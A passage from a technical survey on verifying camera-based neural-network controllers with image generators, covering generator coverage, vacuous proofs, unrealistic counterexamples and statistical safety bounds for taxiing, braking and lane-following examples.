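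p + D/(L√(2π)) · exp(−q²/2) ≤ 1

where q is the point below which the bell curve has probability p/2. If L equals D, precision cannot exceed about 64%, so at least 36% of the generated images belong to neither group. If L is ten times D, the limit rises to about 96%.

A steeper generator passes through the gap more quickly, so it draws fewer images there. Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022), in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, show how steep it has to be. To reproduce two equally common bell-shaped clusters exactly, each with standard deviation σ and with their centres a distance m apart, a generator needs

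L ≥ σ · exp(m²/8σ²)

For m = 6σ, this is about 90σ. For m = 10σ, it is about 270,000σ.

A steep generator improves these scores more than it helps a proof. It makes the images in the gap rarer, but they remain in the latent box, so the controller still has to handle all of them. It also produces a wide range of images from a small range of latent values, which tends to loosen the verifier's bounds.

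Tanielian and colleagues discard samples from the parts of latent space where the image changes fastest. An analyst could cut the same parts out of the latent box and prove the property on the remaining pieces. This would be legitimate as long as the analyst states which pieces the proof covers and measures recall on those pieces alone.

Salmona and colleagues found in experiments that diffusion models, which turn noise into an image over many small steps, seem to avoid the problem. But in their formulation, the noise at every step counts as an input. With 128 pixels and 50 steps, the model would have 6,528 inputs instead of two latents, losing the small input space that made these proofs possible. The verifier would also have to analyse the same network 50 times in a row.

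### Do real images form separate groups?

Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022) argue in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* that common image collections lie on several disconnected manifolds rather than one. They proved that a continuous generator with a connected latent distribution cannot represent such data. They then trained a separate generator for each class of image and compared the results with those of a single generator that used the same amount of computation.

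Using separate generators instead of a single one improved FID from 19.1 to 13.5 for handwritten digits and from 51.2 to 36.8 for pictures of clothing. Separate generators for randomly chosen groups of images did worse than a single one on both collections, so extra parameters do not explain the improvement. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, separate generators had a worse FID than a single one (209.9 against 145.0). Brown and colleagues attribute this to the small number of images per class.

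They also estimated how many dimensions each class has, and found that the number differs between classes in most collections. Drawing an 8, for instance, probably involves more choices than drawing a 1. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) accepts both findings as evidence for several manifolds.

The evidence is indirect because it relies on FID, and it comes from images of digits and clothing, which vary far more than the view from one runway. The dashes of the centreline come into view gradually as an aircraft rolls forward, so connectedness probably does the taxiing generator little harm. It is more likely to matter for differences that arise suddenly, such as a switched-on runway light or another type of car ahead.

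Separate generators would also be fairly easy to use in a grid-based proof. For each cell, the verifier could bound the steering commands for each generator and add all the resulting successors to the cell's list. The proof would then cover images of a clear road and of a road with a car on it, but not images of half-transparent cars. Its running time would grow roughly in proportion to the number of generators.

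### From a sample to a miss rate

Even a good distance measure gives results only for the images in the sample. If an engineer checks 10,000 held-out images and finds that every one is within r of the nearest generated image at its state, the engineer still has to estimate how often the camera might record an image farther away than r.

If the miss rate p is the true share of such images, 10,000 independent images contain none of them with probability (1 − p)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% at p = 0.0003. If none are found, the miss rate is below about 0.03% with 95% confidence.

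At 20 images per second, a controller receives 320 images in a 16-second run. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of them is a miss is at most the sum of the probabilities for each image, which is 320 × 0.0003, or nearly 10%. To lower this bound to 0.1% per run, the engineer would need about 960,000 images without a miss.

The 10% is an upper limit on how often a run contains a frame that the generator doesn't cover. It isn't the probability of a crash, because the controller may well handle such a frame correctly. The true figure may be much lower, but 10,000 images are too few to show that.

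The calculation depends on how the engineer collects the images:

- They must be independent. Successive frames from one drive look much alike, so 10,000 of them contain far less information than 10,000 separate drives would.
- They must come from the same mix of states, weather and places as the images in operation. The controller's own steering affects this mix, so images from a human driver may not be representative.
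- They must play no part in training the generator or in choosing between several versions of it.
- The search must use the latent box from the proof, and the recorded states must be accurate.

The engineer doesn't have to choose r in advance. The same limit on the miss rate holds if r is the largest distance in the sample. But the limit no longer holds if the engineer discards a few awkward images first.

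Sampling whole runs avoids the assumption that frames are independent. If 31 independent runs of 320 frames contain no miss, the share of runs with a miss is below 9.2% with 95% confidence. This takes about the same number of images and gives nearly the same limit, which holds however similar successive frames are. The runs must still be representative and use the controller that the engineer intends to deploy.

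Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025) assume in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* that a limit holds for every possible image, but no finite sample can establish such a limit.

### Why an average is not enough

Scores such as Chamfer coverage and root-mean-square error are averages, and very different sets of errors can have the same average. An average error of 0.04 over 10,000 images might mean that every image has an error of 0.04, or that 9,800 images have an error of 0.03 and the other 200 have an error of 0.53. Those 200 could all show a low sun shining into the lens.

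Markov's inequality gives the only general limit on how many images can have errors far above the average. At most one image in ten can have an error ten times the average or more, which is no help for a run of 320 frames. The average also depends on how often each condition occurs in the sample, so adding thousands of easy images from clear days lowers it without making the generator any better at drawing a low sun.

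The recall curve keeps this information at its far end. Vashist and colleagues similarly recommend looking at the individual distances behind their average, which show which photographs a generator covers worst. For a camera-based controller, these photographs would indicate which conditions to add to the training data.

### When pixel distance misses what matters

Two changes to an image can be the same size but affect the controller very differently. In a 128-pixel image, brightening every pixel by 0.05 and darkening two pixels by 0.4 both produce a Euclidean distance of 0.57 from the original. The brightening has no effect on the taxiing controller, because its preprocessing removes uniform changes in brightness, but darkening the two pixels could erase part of the centreline.

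A small pixel distance is therefore reassuring only if the controller's output changes little over that distance. This is doubtful for the taxiing network, because Julian and colleagues made it fail with pixel changes smaller than the distilled generator's typical error on recorded images. A generator's errors are unlikely to be as harmful as those changes, which were optimised to cause failure, but errors of this size don't rule out a wrong steering angle.

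Distances between features don't solve the problem. The networks that compute the features were trained on everyday photographs, so the features may not preserve a slight shift of a centreline in a tiny greyscale image.

An alternative is to compare the controller's outputs on generated and recorded images. Geng and colleagues include this comparison in their training loss, and Akinwande and colleagues also compared the perception network's estimates from the two kinds of image. A recall metric could similarly count the recorded images for which some generated image at the same state leads to nearly the same steering angle.

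The steering angle varies continuously with the latent values over the box, so the possible angles at one state form an interval. If a recorded image's steering angle lies in that interval, some generated image produces exactly the same angle, and there is no need to search for the nearest image. But this result holds for only one controller, and the match may be a coincidence, since the network could give a plausible angle for a recorded image that looks nothing like the generated ones.

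## Can a counterexample be an unrealistic image, and can a proof cover almost nothing?

Both can happen. A generator may produce images that the camera could never record, which leads to unrealistic counterexamples, failures that the verifier finds only on such images. It may also fail to produce images that the camera does record, which can lead to a vacuous guarantee, a correct proof about a set of images too small or too unlike real ones to be informative.

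If a property holds for every image the generator can produce, it also holds for the realistic ones among them, so unrealistic images only make a proof harder to obtain and don't invalidate it. A proof can succeed when it should have failed if the generator can't produce some realistic images, but this gap doesn't invalidate a counterexample. A generator can have both faults, for example if it smears lane markings and never draws shadows.

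### How mode collapse makes a controller look safer

Suppose generator B can produce only some of the images that generator A can produce at each state. Every run that is possible with B is also possible with A, so any starting state that is safe with A is also safe with B. When a generator loses variety in this way, the number of safe starting states can only stay the same or rise.

Katz and colleagues rejected a mode-collapsed generator of taxiing images. It seemed to draw only the gaps between the dashes of the centreline, and its worst match to a recorded image lacked large parts of a dash. Verification with this generator could have missed controller faults that occur only when a dash is in view.

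Suppose an aircraft is 9 metres to the positive side of the centreline and pointing straight ahead. Whenever a dash is in view, the perception network gets the sign wrong and estimates −9 metres. The steering law then gives +6.7 degrees instead of −6.7 and turns the aircraft away from the centreline. If the next image causes the same error, the aircraft is past the 10-metre limit after two seconds. The verifier can find this run if the generator draws the dashes. The collapsed generator draws none, so the verifier may prove the same starting state safe.

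The number of verified cells is therefore a poor basis for choosing between generators, since a generator that draws one easy image per state would probably have the highest count. In practice, a collapsed generator may also draw some bad images that a better one avoids, which can make its count lower.

### Cutting the edges off the taxiing box

The analyst can shrink the set of images without changing the generator by choosing a smaller latent box. Katz and colleagues trained the taxiing generator with both latent variables drawn uniformly from −1 to 1. In their first verification results, latent values near the edges of this square often produced images with artefacts, so they cut the range of each variable to ±0.8, which keeps 64% of the square's area (0.8²).

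The cut made sense because artefacts lead to unrealistic counterexamples. Katz and colleagues also found that it did not significantly worsen recall, so the discarded 36% contained few images needed to match the recorded ones. However, a recall curve summarises 10,000 images, and a small group that only the edges could match would barely affect it. An engineer can look for such a group by computing each recorded image's distance from the generator with both boxes and checking the images whose distance grows most.

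It also matters when the analyst chooses the box. An analyst who already knows which latent values make the controller fail may cut them for that reason while believing they were cut for poor image quality. It is safer to choose the cut from the images alone, before looking at any steering commands, and to report verification results for both boxes.

Even the full square covers a narrow range of conditions. All the training images came from one 200-metre stretch of a single simulated runway, so recall measured on them cannot show whether the generator could produce a skid mark or a taxiway junction from elsewhere on the runway.

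### Four billionths of the braking prior

The braking generator has four latent variables, and Cai and colleagues let each range over ±0.01. Their appendix gives the prior, the distribution from which training draws latent values, as N(0, I). This means four independent bell curves, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Near zero, the height of this curve is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399, so the probability that one latent value falls in the interval is

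P(−0.01 ≤ z ≤ 0.01) ≈ 0.02 × 0.399 = 0.00798

All four must fall in their intervals at once, which has a probability of

0.00798⁴ ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁹

If the prior is as stated, the proof covers about four billionths of it. Ten million random draws would most likely include none from the box. Wider boxes would hold much more:

| Range of each latent variable | Share of the prior in the box |
|---|---|
| ±0.01 | 0.0000004% |
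| ±0.1 | 0.004% |
| ±0.5 | 2.2% |
| ±1 | 22% |
| ±2 | 83% |
| ±3 | 99% |

A small share of the prior can still contain a wide variety of images. Suppose one latent variable z sets the brightness of the road to 0.5 + 0.3 tanh(kz). With k = 1, values of z between −0.01 and 0.01 give a brightness from 0.497 to 0.503, a difference too small to see. With k = 1,000, the same interval covers almost the whole range from 0.2 to 0.8.

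The second kind of generator would have to be extremely steep. No two points in the braking box are more than 0.04 apart, so to turn even one pixel from black (0) to white (1) inside the box, the generator would have to change that pixel's brightness by at least 25 per unit of latent distance. An engineer can measure how varied the box's images are by drawing many of them and comparing their spread with that of images from the whole prior. Cai and colleagues give the size of the box but not the spread of its images.

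Unless the generator is that steep, the proof covers little more than one image for each distance. When Akinwande and colleagues compared almost exactly that image with recorded frames, it matched the scene's average brightness but not its structure, though a difference in training data may partly explain the mismatch. The braking proofs are still a demanding test of verification methods, but they probably provide very little evidence of how the controller performs on varied images.

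Akinwande and colleagues settled every cell of the greyscale benchmark with the same ±0.01 box, so their result has the same limitation. Their description of the taxiing problem also keeps the range of ±0.8. Only their colour model avoids an arbitrary choice, because its box covers every sun height used in training. Cai and colleagues list wider latent ranges among the extensions that would need more scalable verification.

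Two experiments can reveal a vacuous guarantee. One is to fix the latent values at the centre of the box and repeat the analysis. If the verifier proves exactly the same cells, varying the latent values made the proof no harder, which suggests that the images from the box hardly vary. The other is to plant a fault by training a copy of the perception network to misjudge distances in dark scenes, then check whether the verifier finds a collision. If it still proves the cells where braking matters, the proof does not cover dark scenes.

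### Restricting the search to likely images

Unrealistic counterexamples are most common when a verifier may choose any pixel values. Toledo, Shriver and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs*, reduced their number by placing the decoder of a variational autoencoder in front of the network. The verifier then searches the latent box [−c, c]ᵈ, where d is the number of latent variables. The prior is again a standard bell curve for each variable, so c is a number of standard deviations.

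They tested this on a classifier for small pictures of clothing, using 20 properties such as "if the network's answer is sneaker, it must rank sandal above shirt". They ran four search tools and three verifiers to find violations, with and without the decoder, and made five attempts at each property. They set c to 3 and kept the decoder small enough for every verifier to handle, with two latent variables and a single hidden layer of 24 neurons.

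Toledo and colleagues scored each counterexample by passing it through a larger autoencoder 100 times and measuring how closely the outputs resembled it. The median similarity was below 0.1 without the decoder and above 0.6 with it. Without the decoder, counterexamples from the search tools looked like random noise, and those from the verifiers looked like meaningless blocks of grey. With it, most looked somewhat like boots, trousers or sandals. The tools also found fewer counterexamples with the decoder. For example, one search tool found 56 instead of 74.

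However, counterexamples found with the decoder tended to score higher than real test images, even though they can hardly be more realistic. This is probably because autoencoders produce smooth, slightly blurred pictures, which another autoencoder can easily reproduce. The score can therefore distinguish clothing from noise but cannot show that a picture is realistic in detail.

The same experiment also shows how a proof can cover too little. Without the decoder, the verifiers proved none of the properties. With it, one verifier completed 25 proofs. It ran each property five times, so these proofs cover at least five of the 20 properties. But they apply only to the images that the decoder's 24 neurons can generate from two numbers, and a collection of clothing surely varies in more than two ways. Toledo and colleagues say that such proofs need further work to guarantee that the generator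 represents the data faithfully.

They then trained 90 autoencoders with between 1 and 32 latent variables. Those with one or two gave counterexamples with slightly higher similarity scores, which they attribute to a less diverse set of good images. Larger latent spaces allowed more variety but also stranger pictures, such as a sandal that seemed to be printed on a shirt. Reducing one of the two errors tended to increase the other.

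The meaning of c also depends on the number of latent variables. A box that spans ±3 in each variable holds 99.5% of the prior with two variables but only 25% with 512, the number in the models that Toledo and colleagues trained on drone camera images. An analyst should therefore report the share of the prior inside the whole box as well as the range of each variable.

### Density regions that a verifier can handle

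In an ordinary generator, likely latent values don't necessarily produce likely images. The generator may stretch a small region of latent space over a wide range of images, which makes each of them rare. It may also map many latent values to nearly the same image, which makes that image common.

A normalising flow makes it possible to account for this. It is an invertible network with as many latent variables as pixels, so each image corresponds to exactly one set of latent values and its probability density can be computed. *VeriFlow* (Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner, 2024) presents a flow whose high-density regions have a shape that verifiers can handle.

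Its main building block, an additive coupling layer, leaves some of its inputs unchanged and uses them to shift the rest. With two inputs, a and b, such a layer might compute

(a, b) → (a, b + ReLU(a))

This slides points up by an amount that depends on a, like pushing a pack of cards out of line. It changes a region's shape but not its area, so each output has the same density as the latent values that produced it. The flow may also rescale the result, but by the same factor everywhere, so the most likely latent values still produce the most likely images.

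Abu Zaid and colleagues combined such layers with a prior whose density depends only on the sum of the absolute latent values. With the Laplace distribution, for example, the most likely half of two-pixel images comes from latent values a and b with |a| + |b| ≤ 1.68. Straight lines bound this region, so a verifier can use it directly as its input set.

One test used handwritten digits of 10 by 10 pixels, with a separate flow for each digit. The property required the classifier to be confident whenever it recognised a 7 or an 8. Without the flow, the counterexamples were noise. When the verifier was restricted to the most likely 1% of images, they resembled a 7 and an 8.

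With this restriction, a proof may cover almost nothing. In a separate test, the verifiers proved that classifiers with up to 15 layers recognise a generated 0 correctly, but only for part of the most likely 1% of images. The full region did not have the shape that one of the verifiers requires. The proof does not cover the other 99% of images, which include most ordinary handwriting.

Not every image in the most likely 1% is realistic, either. With 100 latent variables and a Laplace prior, the sizes of the latent values usually add up to about 100, an average of about 1 each. The most likely 1% are those with a total below about 78. This includes the point where one latent value is 78 and all the others are 0, yet the chance of drawing a single value that large is about 10⁻³⁴. The flow was not trained on anything like it, so the resulting image may be nonsense.

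Abu Zaid and colleagues found that solvers tend to choose such extreme points, and that the images were often unlike the training data even when the region was supposed to contain only the most typical 1%. They got better images with a different prior, in which the typical total does not grow with the number of latent variables. They still describe calibrating these regions as an open challenge.

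An engineer can use a flow, like an autoencoder, to check whether a recorded image lies in the verified region. But the closed-loop proofs need a small input space, and a flow for the taxiing aircraft would need 128 latent variables instead of two. Diffusion models have the same problem.

### Validity checks by autoencoder

Another approach leaves the search unrestricted and filters its results. In *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021) trained a variational autoencoder on the same data as the network under test. They used it to estimate the probability of rebuilding each image from its own latent values, and rejected images whose probability fell below a threshold. They set the threshold by comparing valid images with images from an unrelated collection, such as clothing when the valid images were handwritten digits.

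They applied the check to three programs that generate test images for neural networks. On average, it rejected 42% of the images, and for one program it rejected all of them. They also added the autoencoder's estimate to the search objective of another of the programs, so that the search favoured likely images from the start. The average time to find a valid test fell from 4.7 to 1.7 minutes. The same change could help a search for collisions in a control loop produce fewer unrealistic collisions.

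Whether an image is rejected depends on which model checks it. The autoencoder rejected 36% to 46% of the images from a program called DLFuzz for three of the digit classifiers, and less than 1% for the fourth. When Dola and colleagues replaced the autoencoder with PixelCNN++, a different kind of generative model, it rejected all of DLFuzz's images for all four classifiers.

Such a check can also fail completely. An autoencoder trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs of animals and vehicles, can assign a higher likelihood to pictures of house numbers than to its own training photographs. Dola and colleagues knew of this problem and chose datasets that do not have it, so their results do not show how often it would occur on others.

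An image can have high probability density and still be unrealistic. Suppose that each pixel in a set of recorded images varies independently around mid-grey, following a bell curve. The image with the highest density is then uniform grey, although no recorded image looks like that. For a camera-based controller, a check based on density might likewise accept a smooth picture of a road with its markings missing.

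If the check rejects a realistic image, an engineer may dismiss a real fault in the controller, which is worse than wasting some time investigating an unrealistic image that the check accepted. Dola and colleagues chose the threshold that best balanced the two kinds of mistake, but a safety analysis should accept more false alarms to miss fewer faults.

### How people judge generated images

In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) asked 220 people to judge images from five test generators. An image counted as valid if a person could confidently give it one of the permitted labels. Automated checks, which also used autoencoders, rated 84% of the images as valid and agreed with people 78% of the time. The checks had trouble with detailed images, and with simple ones that differed from the training data but were clear to people. An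 unusual but possible camera image, such as a road under a very low sun, could easily be in the second group.

Some valid images no longer showed what they were supposed to show. For example, a generator might change a 4 until people read it as a 9, and the classifier would then be right to answer 9. The automated checks miss this because a 9 is a normal digit. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) therefore relied on 364 people instead of automated checks, with two judging each image.

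The equivalent error in a control loop is an image that shows the wrong state. Suppose the generator should draw the runway from 3 metres off the centreline but draws it from 5 metres. The image may look realistic, and the perception network may correctly estimate 5 metres, but the verifier will count a 2-metre error. People are unlikely to notice the mistake in an image of 8 by 16 pixels, because they cannot judge distances by eye to within a few tens of centimetres.

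Riccio and Tonella also distinguish validity from realism. A digitally altered photograph of a dog can be recognisable as a dog but look nothing like a real photograph. A camera-based controller needs a stricter test than validity or realism, namely whether the camera could record this image at this state.

### Sorting a counterexample

A simulator and a set of recorded images make that test possible, at least approximately. When the verifier returns a state, a set of latent values and a wrong command, an engineer can proceed as follows:

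1. Generate the image again and run the controller on it in higher-precision arithmetic, as Akinwande and colleagues do for every collision they find. This rules out a rounding error but does not show that the image is realistic.
2. Search the recorded images for the one closest to the generated image, looking only at images taken at nearly the same state.
3. Render the same state in the simulator under many conditions, such as different positions along the runway or different heights of the sun, and find the closest rendering.
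4. Run the controller on the recorded image and on all the renderings.

The engineer can decide what counts as close by measuring the distances between held-out recorded images and their nearest generated images. For example, if 95% of these distances are below 0.4, a counterexample is suspicious if the nearest recorded or rendered image at the same state is 0.9 away.

| Is there a close real or rendered image? | Does the controller fail on any real or rendered image at this state? | Likely explanation | Next step |
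|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The controller has a fault. | Repair the controller. |
| Yes | No | A small change in the image changes the command. | Test more images nearby, with realistic noise. |
| No | Yes | The controller has a fault, and the generator is also inaccurate. | Repair both. |
| No | No | The counterexample is probably unrealistic. | Improve the generator or cut the latent box, then verify again. |

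A counterexample in the second row may still reveal a real problem, even though the controller handles the real image correctly. If a barely visible difference is enough to produce the wrong command, some other real image may produce it too.

The last row includes the word "probably" because both searches can miss the relevant condition. The recordings may not include it, and the simulator may be unable to render it. The engineer should also measure recall again after cutting the latent box.

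A collision in a control loop involves a series of images, so checking them one at a time is not enough. The engineer should also repeat the run in the simulator from the same starting state, because once one command differs, the states and images that follow will differ too. Repeating the run with the original generator and constant latent values shows whether the collision depends on changes between images that could not occur in reality, such as flickering light.

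Suppose the verifier finds that the controller steers the taxiing aircraft outwards from 9 metres off the centreline, on an image that shows the runway's edge line twice. No recorded image is close to it. The engineer renders that state in X-Plane every 5 metres along the 200-metre stretch, and the controller steers inwards on all 41 images. The double line is then probably an artefact. If the controller had steered outwards on even one of the 41, the unrealistic image would have led the engineer to a real fault.

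## When does a guarantee over generated images hold for a real camera?

An engineer can replay a counterexample in a simulator to see whether the controller fails. A proof can't be checked this way because it covers infinitely many runs of the surrogate system, none of which involve the camera. To conclude that the vehicle is safe, engineers must also show that the generated images represent the camera's. Researchers disagree about how useful a proof is until someone establishes this.

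Researchers who verify surrogate systems concede that their proofs do not formally extend to the real camera. Akinwande and colleagues write that "no formal guarantee relates the surrogate to the camera it replaces". Cai and colleagues made the same concession while defending their proofs as analysis that goes beyond simulation.

In *Bridging Dimensions*, Geng, Baldauf and colleagues (2023) object that methods relying on image generators cannot guarantee a generator's accuracy or "relation to reality", so their results depend on "a major falsifiable assumption". They therefore avoid image generators. But if the assumption is falsifiable, engineers can at least test it with measurements, provided it is stated precisely.

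### A condition that carries the proof over

Ma and colleagues provide such a statement. They assume that for every state x and every environment e, there is some z in the latent box Z with

‖P(x, e) − G(x, z)‖ ≤ ε

In other words, every image the camera can record at a given state lies within distance ε of some image the generator can produce at that state. The generator may also produce images the camera never records.

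The verifier has to allow for this distance by checking the controller on every image within ε of a generated one. Let Rₜ be the set of states that the real control loop can reach t steps after a given start. Let R̂ₜ be the set that the surrogate system can reach if its images may be off by up to ε. The proof that Rₜ always lies inside R̂ₜ is by induction:

1. At t = 0, both sets contain only the starting state.
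2. Suppose that Rₜ lies inside R̂ₜ, and take any state x′ that the real loop can reach at step t + 1. The loop got there from some state x in Rₜ, in some environment e, so x′ = D(x, C(P(x, e))).
3. The state x is also in R̂ₜ. By the assumption, the real image P(x, e) lies within ε of some generated image at x, so it is one of the images that the verifier has to consider.
4. The surrogate system can therefore reach x′ too, which puts x′ in R̂ₜ₊₁.

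If none of the sets R̂ₜ up to step K contains an unsafe state, the real loop is safe for K steps as well.

The induction uses the assumption only at states in R̂ₜ, so an engineer can ignore images from parts of the state space that the computed sets never enter. Letting the latent values change freely at every step loosens the bounds, but it avoids a stronger assumption. The generated images closest to two successive camera frames may have quite different latent values, so a proof that held these values constant would have to assume that a single z gives a close match throughout the run.

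A larger ε makes the proof harder. In the earlier example, a vehicle halves its offset at each step, give or take 0.1 metres, in a lane whose edge is 1.5 metres from the centreline. Suppose an image error of ε can shift the vehicle's next position by up to 2ε metres. With ε = 0.05, the uncertainty per step grows to 0.2 metres, and a vehicle that starts within 1 metre of the centreline provably stays in its lane. With ε = 0.5, the uncertainty grows to 1.1 metres and the computed offset can reach 1.6 metres after one step, so the proof fails, although the real vehicle may be safe.

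### From sampled starts to a probability

Ma and colleagues do not divide the state space into cells. They draw N starting states at random and analyse the runs from each one separately. Each analysis begins at a single point, so it avoids the looseness that wide cells cause. If V of the N starts pass, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

share of safe starts ≥ V/N − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N))

This follows from Hoeffding's inequality: the share of passes in a random sample differs from the true share by t or more with probability at most 2exp(−2Nt²). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for t gives the square root.

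They call the method semi-probabilistic because only the starting state is random. For a start that passes, the guarantee covers every sequence of environments.

With 2,000 starts and δ = 0.05, the formula subtracts √(3.69/4,000), or 0.030, so the guarantee can't exceed about 0.970 even if every start passes. In that case, an exact calculation would give a much stronger guarantee. If 0.15% of all starts would fail the analysis, a random sample of 2,000 would miss all of them only about 5% of the time. So 2,000 passes show with 95% confidence that at least 99.85% of starts are safe, given the assumption about ε.

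| Starts, all of which pass | Bound from the formula | Exact bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 97.0% | 99.85% |
| 20,000 | 99.0% | 99.985% |
| 200,000 | 99.7% | 99.9985% |

Both bounds apply only if the vehicle's starts in operation follow the same distribution as the sample.

### Training a controller to pass

The other half of the method trains controllers that are easier to prove safe. Ma and colleagues begin with a controller that already performs well and add a safety loss to its training:

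L_safety = (|u| + |l|)/(K − 1)

Here u and l are the verifier's upper and lower bounds on a safety score after K steps, such as the offset from the lane centre. If the offset after 11 steps is bounded between −0.4 and 0.6 metres, the loss is (0.6 + 0.4)/10 = 0.1. The verifier computes these bounds with differentiable operations, so training can adjust the controller's weights to narrow them.

A second loss term preserves the controller's original performance. The program also keeps a list of the starting states with the largest safety losses and returns to them more often. It begins with short runs and gradually increases K.

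Because this training uses the generator, the controller may adapt to the generator's peculiarities. More proofs would then succeed without the controller becoming safer on real images. But the training may also make the controller less sensitive to small image changes, so that a proof could hold for a larger ε. Determining which effect is stronger would require testing the finished controller on recorded images that were not used to train either the controller or the generator.

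### Taxiing, lane following and a drone

Ma and colleagues tested the method in three simulators and on a miniature car:

| Task | Images used to train the generator | Image size | Safety limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft taxiing in X-Plane | 20,000 | 8 × 16 | 12.5 m from the centreline |
| Lane following in CARLA | 20,000 | 8 × 16 | 1 m from the lane centre |
| Lane following with an F1Tenth car | 400 real images, after training on CARLA | 8 × 16 | 1 m from the lane centre |
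| Drone flight in the AirSim simulator | 20,000 | 64 × 64 | Altitude from 0.2 to 15 m, roll and pitch up to 69° |

Each generator has ten latent variables, which range from −1 to 1. The generators for taxiing and lane following have four layers of 256 neurons, much like the one Katz and colleagues used. According to the first version of the paper, Ma and colleagues also distilled each of these from a larger convolutional GAN.

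The CARLA images cover several towns and a range of environmental conditions, so they vary more than images from a single stretch of runway. The camera is up to 0.8 metres off the lane centre, with a heading error of up to 0.15 radians (8.6 degrees).

The F1Tenth car, a one-tenth-scale racing car with a camera on the front, drove through a model city. The researchers recorded 400 images there, labelled each by hand with the car's state, and used them to adjust the generator they had trained on CARLA.

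They compared their controllers with two from reinforcement learning methods that include safety constraints and one from VSRL, which uses verification during training but has to verify the controller over its entire input space. The new controllers had higher guaranteed probabilities of safety in all four tasks. They also earned about as much reward as the reinforcement learning controllers in taxiing and lane following, and clearly more in the drone task. Training with VSRL failed for the drone because verifying a controller on every possible 64-by-64 image is computationally infeasible.

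These results are weaker where the safety limits extend beyond the range of the training images, as some do. In CARLA, the generator learned from images taken up to 0.8 metres off centre, but the property allows the car to move 1 metre off centre. Between 0.8 and 1 metre, the verifier relies on images unlike any in the training data. The taxiing experiment has the same problem, since its training images were taken up to 10 metres from the centreline and its limit is 12.5 metres.

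The limit of 1 metre for the miniature car is also surprisingly loose. If it refers to distances in the model city, it corresponds to 10 metres on a full-size road. The drone's task is to avoid an obstacle, but the paper lists limits only on altitude and tilt, so a drone could satisfy them and still fly into the obstacle.

In X-Plane, Ma and colleagues also replaced the GAN with a diffusion model. It runs in a single step, in which a network predicts the noise in a random image and subtracts it. A small decoder generates the random image from a few latent values, so the verifier doesn't need one input per pixel. The controller trained with the GAN earned more reward and had better safety bounds than the one trained with the diffusion model, but the bounds could also be better because the GAN generates less varied images.

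### Did the experiments meet the condition?

To check their assumption, Ma and colleagues used gradient search to find latent values that reproduced each image in a separate test set as closely as possible. They repeated this for generators with 2 to 64 latent variables. The average squared pixel error fell rapidly as the number of latent variables grew, and was already low with fairly few.

Gradient search can only overstate these errors, but the theorem requires a limit on the largest error over all states and environments, and an average does not provide one. The conference paper also does not say whether the search stayed inside the latent box that the verifier used.

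Neither the first version nor the conference paper gives a value of ε for the verified runs. The description of those runs explains how α,β-CROWN bounds the controller's output and how the dynamics then give the next range of states, but it mentions no margin around the generated images. If the margin was zero, the published probabilities apply only to the surrogate system, because the theorem does not extend them to the camera. The code is public, so other researchers can check what margin was used.

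A realistic margin might have made the proofs fail. Akinwande and colleagues measured an error of 0.0407 per pixel for the distilled taxiing generator, which comes to a Euclidean distance of 0.0407 × √128, or 0.46, over the whole image. Searching for the nearest generated images would have given a smaller distance.

The disturbances that steered Julian and colleagues' aircraft off the taxiway amount to a distance of at most 0.32. A verifier that allows ε = 0.46 must cover disturbances of that size around every generated image, so it could hardly prove that aircraft's controller safe. Controllers trained with the safety loss may tolerate larger disturbances.

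Larger images make the problem worse. With the same error per pixel, the distance for the drone's 4,096-pixel images would be almost six times as large.

### Replacing the worst case with a miss rate

Sampling can't establish a worst case, but a weaker version of the theorem doesn't need one. Suppose a fraction q of real runs contain at least one image farther than ε from every generated image for the same state. The induction still works for all other runs, so if at least 97% of starts pass the analysis, a real run is safe with probability at least 0.97 − q.

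An engineer can estimate q by recording whole runs. If 2,000 independent runs contain no such image, q is below 0.15% with 95% confidence. The probability of a safe run is then at least 96.8%. Each of the two estimates may be wrong 5% of the time, so the confidence in the combined result is at least 90%.

However, the same 2,000 runs also test the controller directly. If none ends in failure, the failure rate is below 0.15% with 95% confidence, a much stronger result than 3.2%. When an engineer can drive enough representative runs, the proof adds nothing to the estimate of how often the vehicle fails under those conditions.

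A proof is more useful where test drives are dangerous or the relevant conditions are rare. A parked car can safely photograph an obstacle from 2 metres away, and the engineer can compare the photograph with the images generated for that distance. Testing the controller at that distance and 10 metres per second would risk a crash. If a start passes, the proof also covers rare combinations of latent values that may never occur in 2,000 runs.

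### Matching commands instead of pixels

The theorem also works under the weaker requirement of Geng and colleagues, that only the controller's commands have to match. Assume that for every x and e there is some z in Z with

|C(P(x, e)) − C(G(x, z))| ≤ η

The verifier then widens the range of commands by η instead of the set of images by ε. The induction is otherwise the same, because the widened range at any state includes the real command.

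η has a direct physical meaning, unlike a distance between images. If the taxiing aircraft's estimates are exact but its front wheel always turns 1 degree too far to one side, the aircraft settles about 1.35 metres from the centreline, where the steering law's correction of 0.74 degrees per metre cancels the error. This offset is well within the 10-metre limit but takes up nearly all of Boeing's 1.5 metres.

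One can also find the largest η for which the proof still succeeds, then test whether the controller stays within that bound on recorded images. A perception contract is a similar bound on the error of the perception network.

The published comparisons do not yet provide such a bound. Geng and colleagues define their training goal as a small average difference between commands over uniformly sampled states. Akinwande and colleagues plot the perception network's median estimate and the range of the middle half of its estimates. Neither summary shows the rare large errors that could cause an accident.

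### Statistical bounds on whole runs

Geng, Baldauf and colleagues measure the difference between entire runs. Their method replaces the camera and the image-based controller with a small network that receives the exact state. They train this network on recordings of what the image-based controller does in a test facility, where extra sensors or human labels supply the state. A standard verifier can then compute the reachable sets of the small network and the dynamics.

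The small network does not behave exactly like the original controller. Geng, Baldauf and colleagues therefore run both from the same randomly chosen starts and record, for each start, the largest distance between the two runs at any time. Conformal prediction turns these distances into a margin. With k calibration runs and a permitted failure probability α, they sort the distances and take the one in position

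r = ⌈(k + 1)(1 − α)⌉

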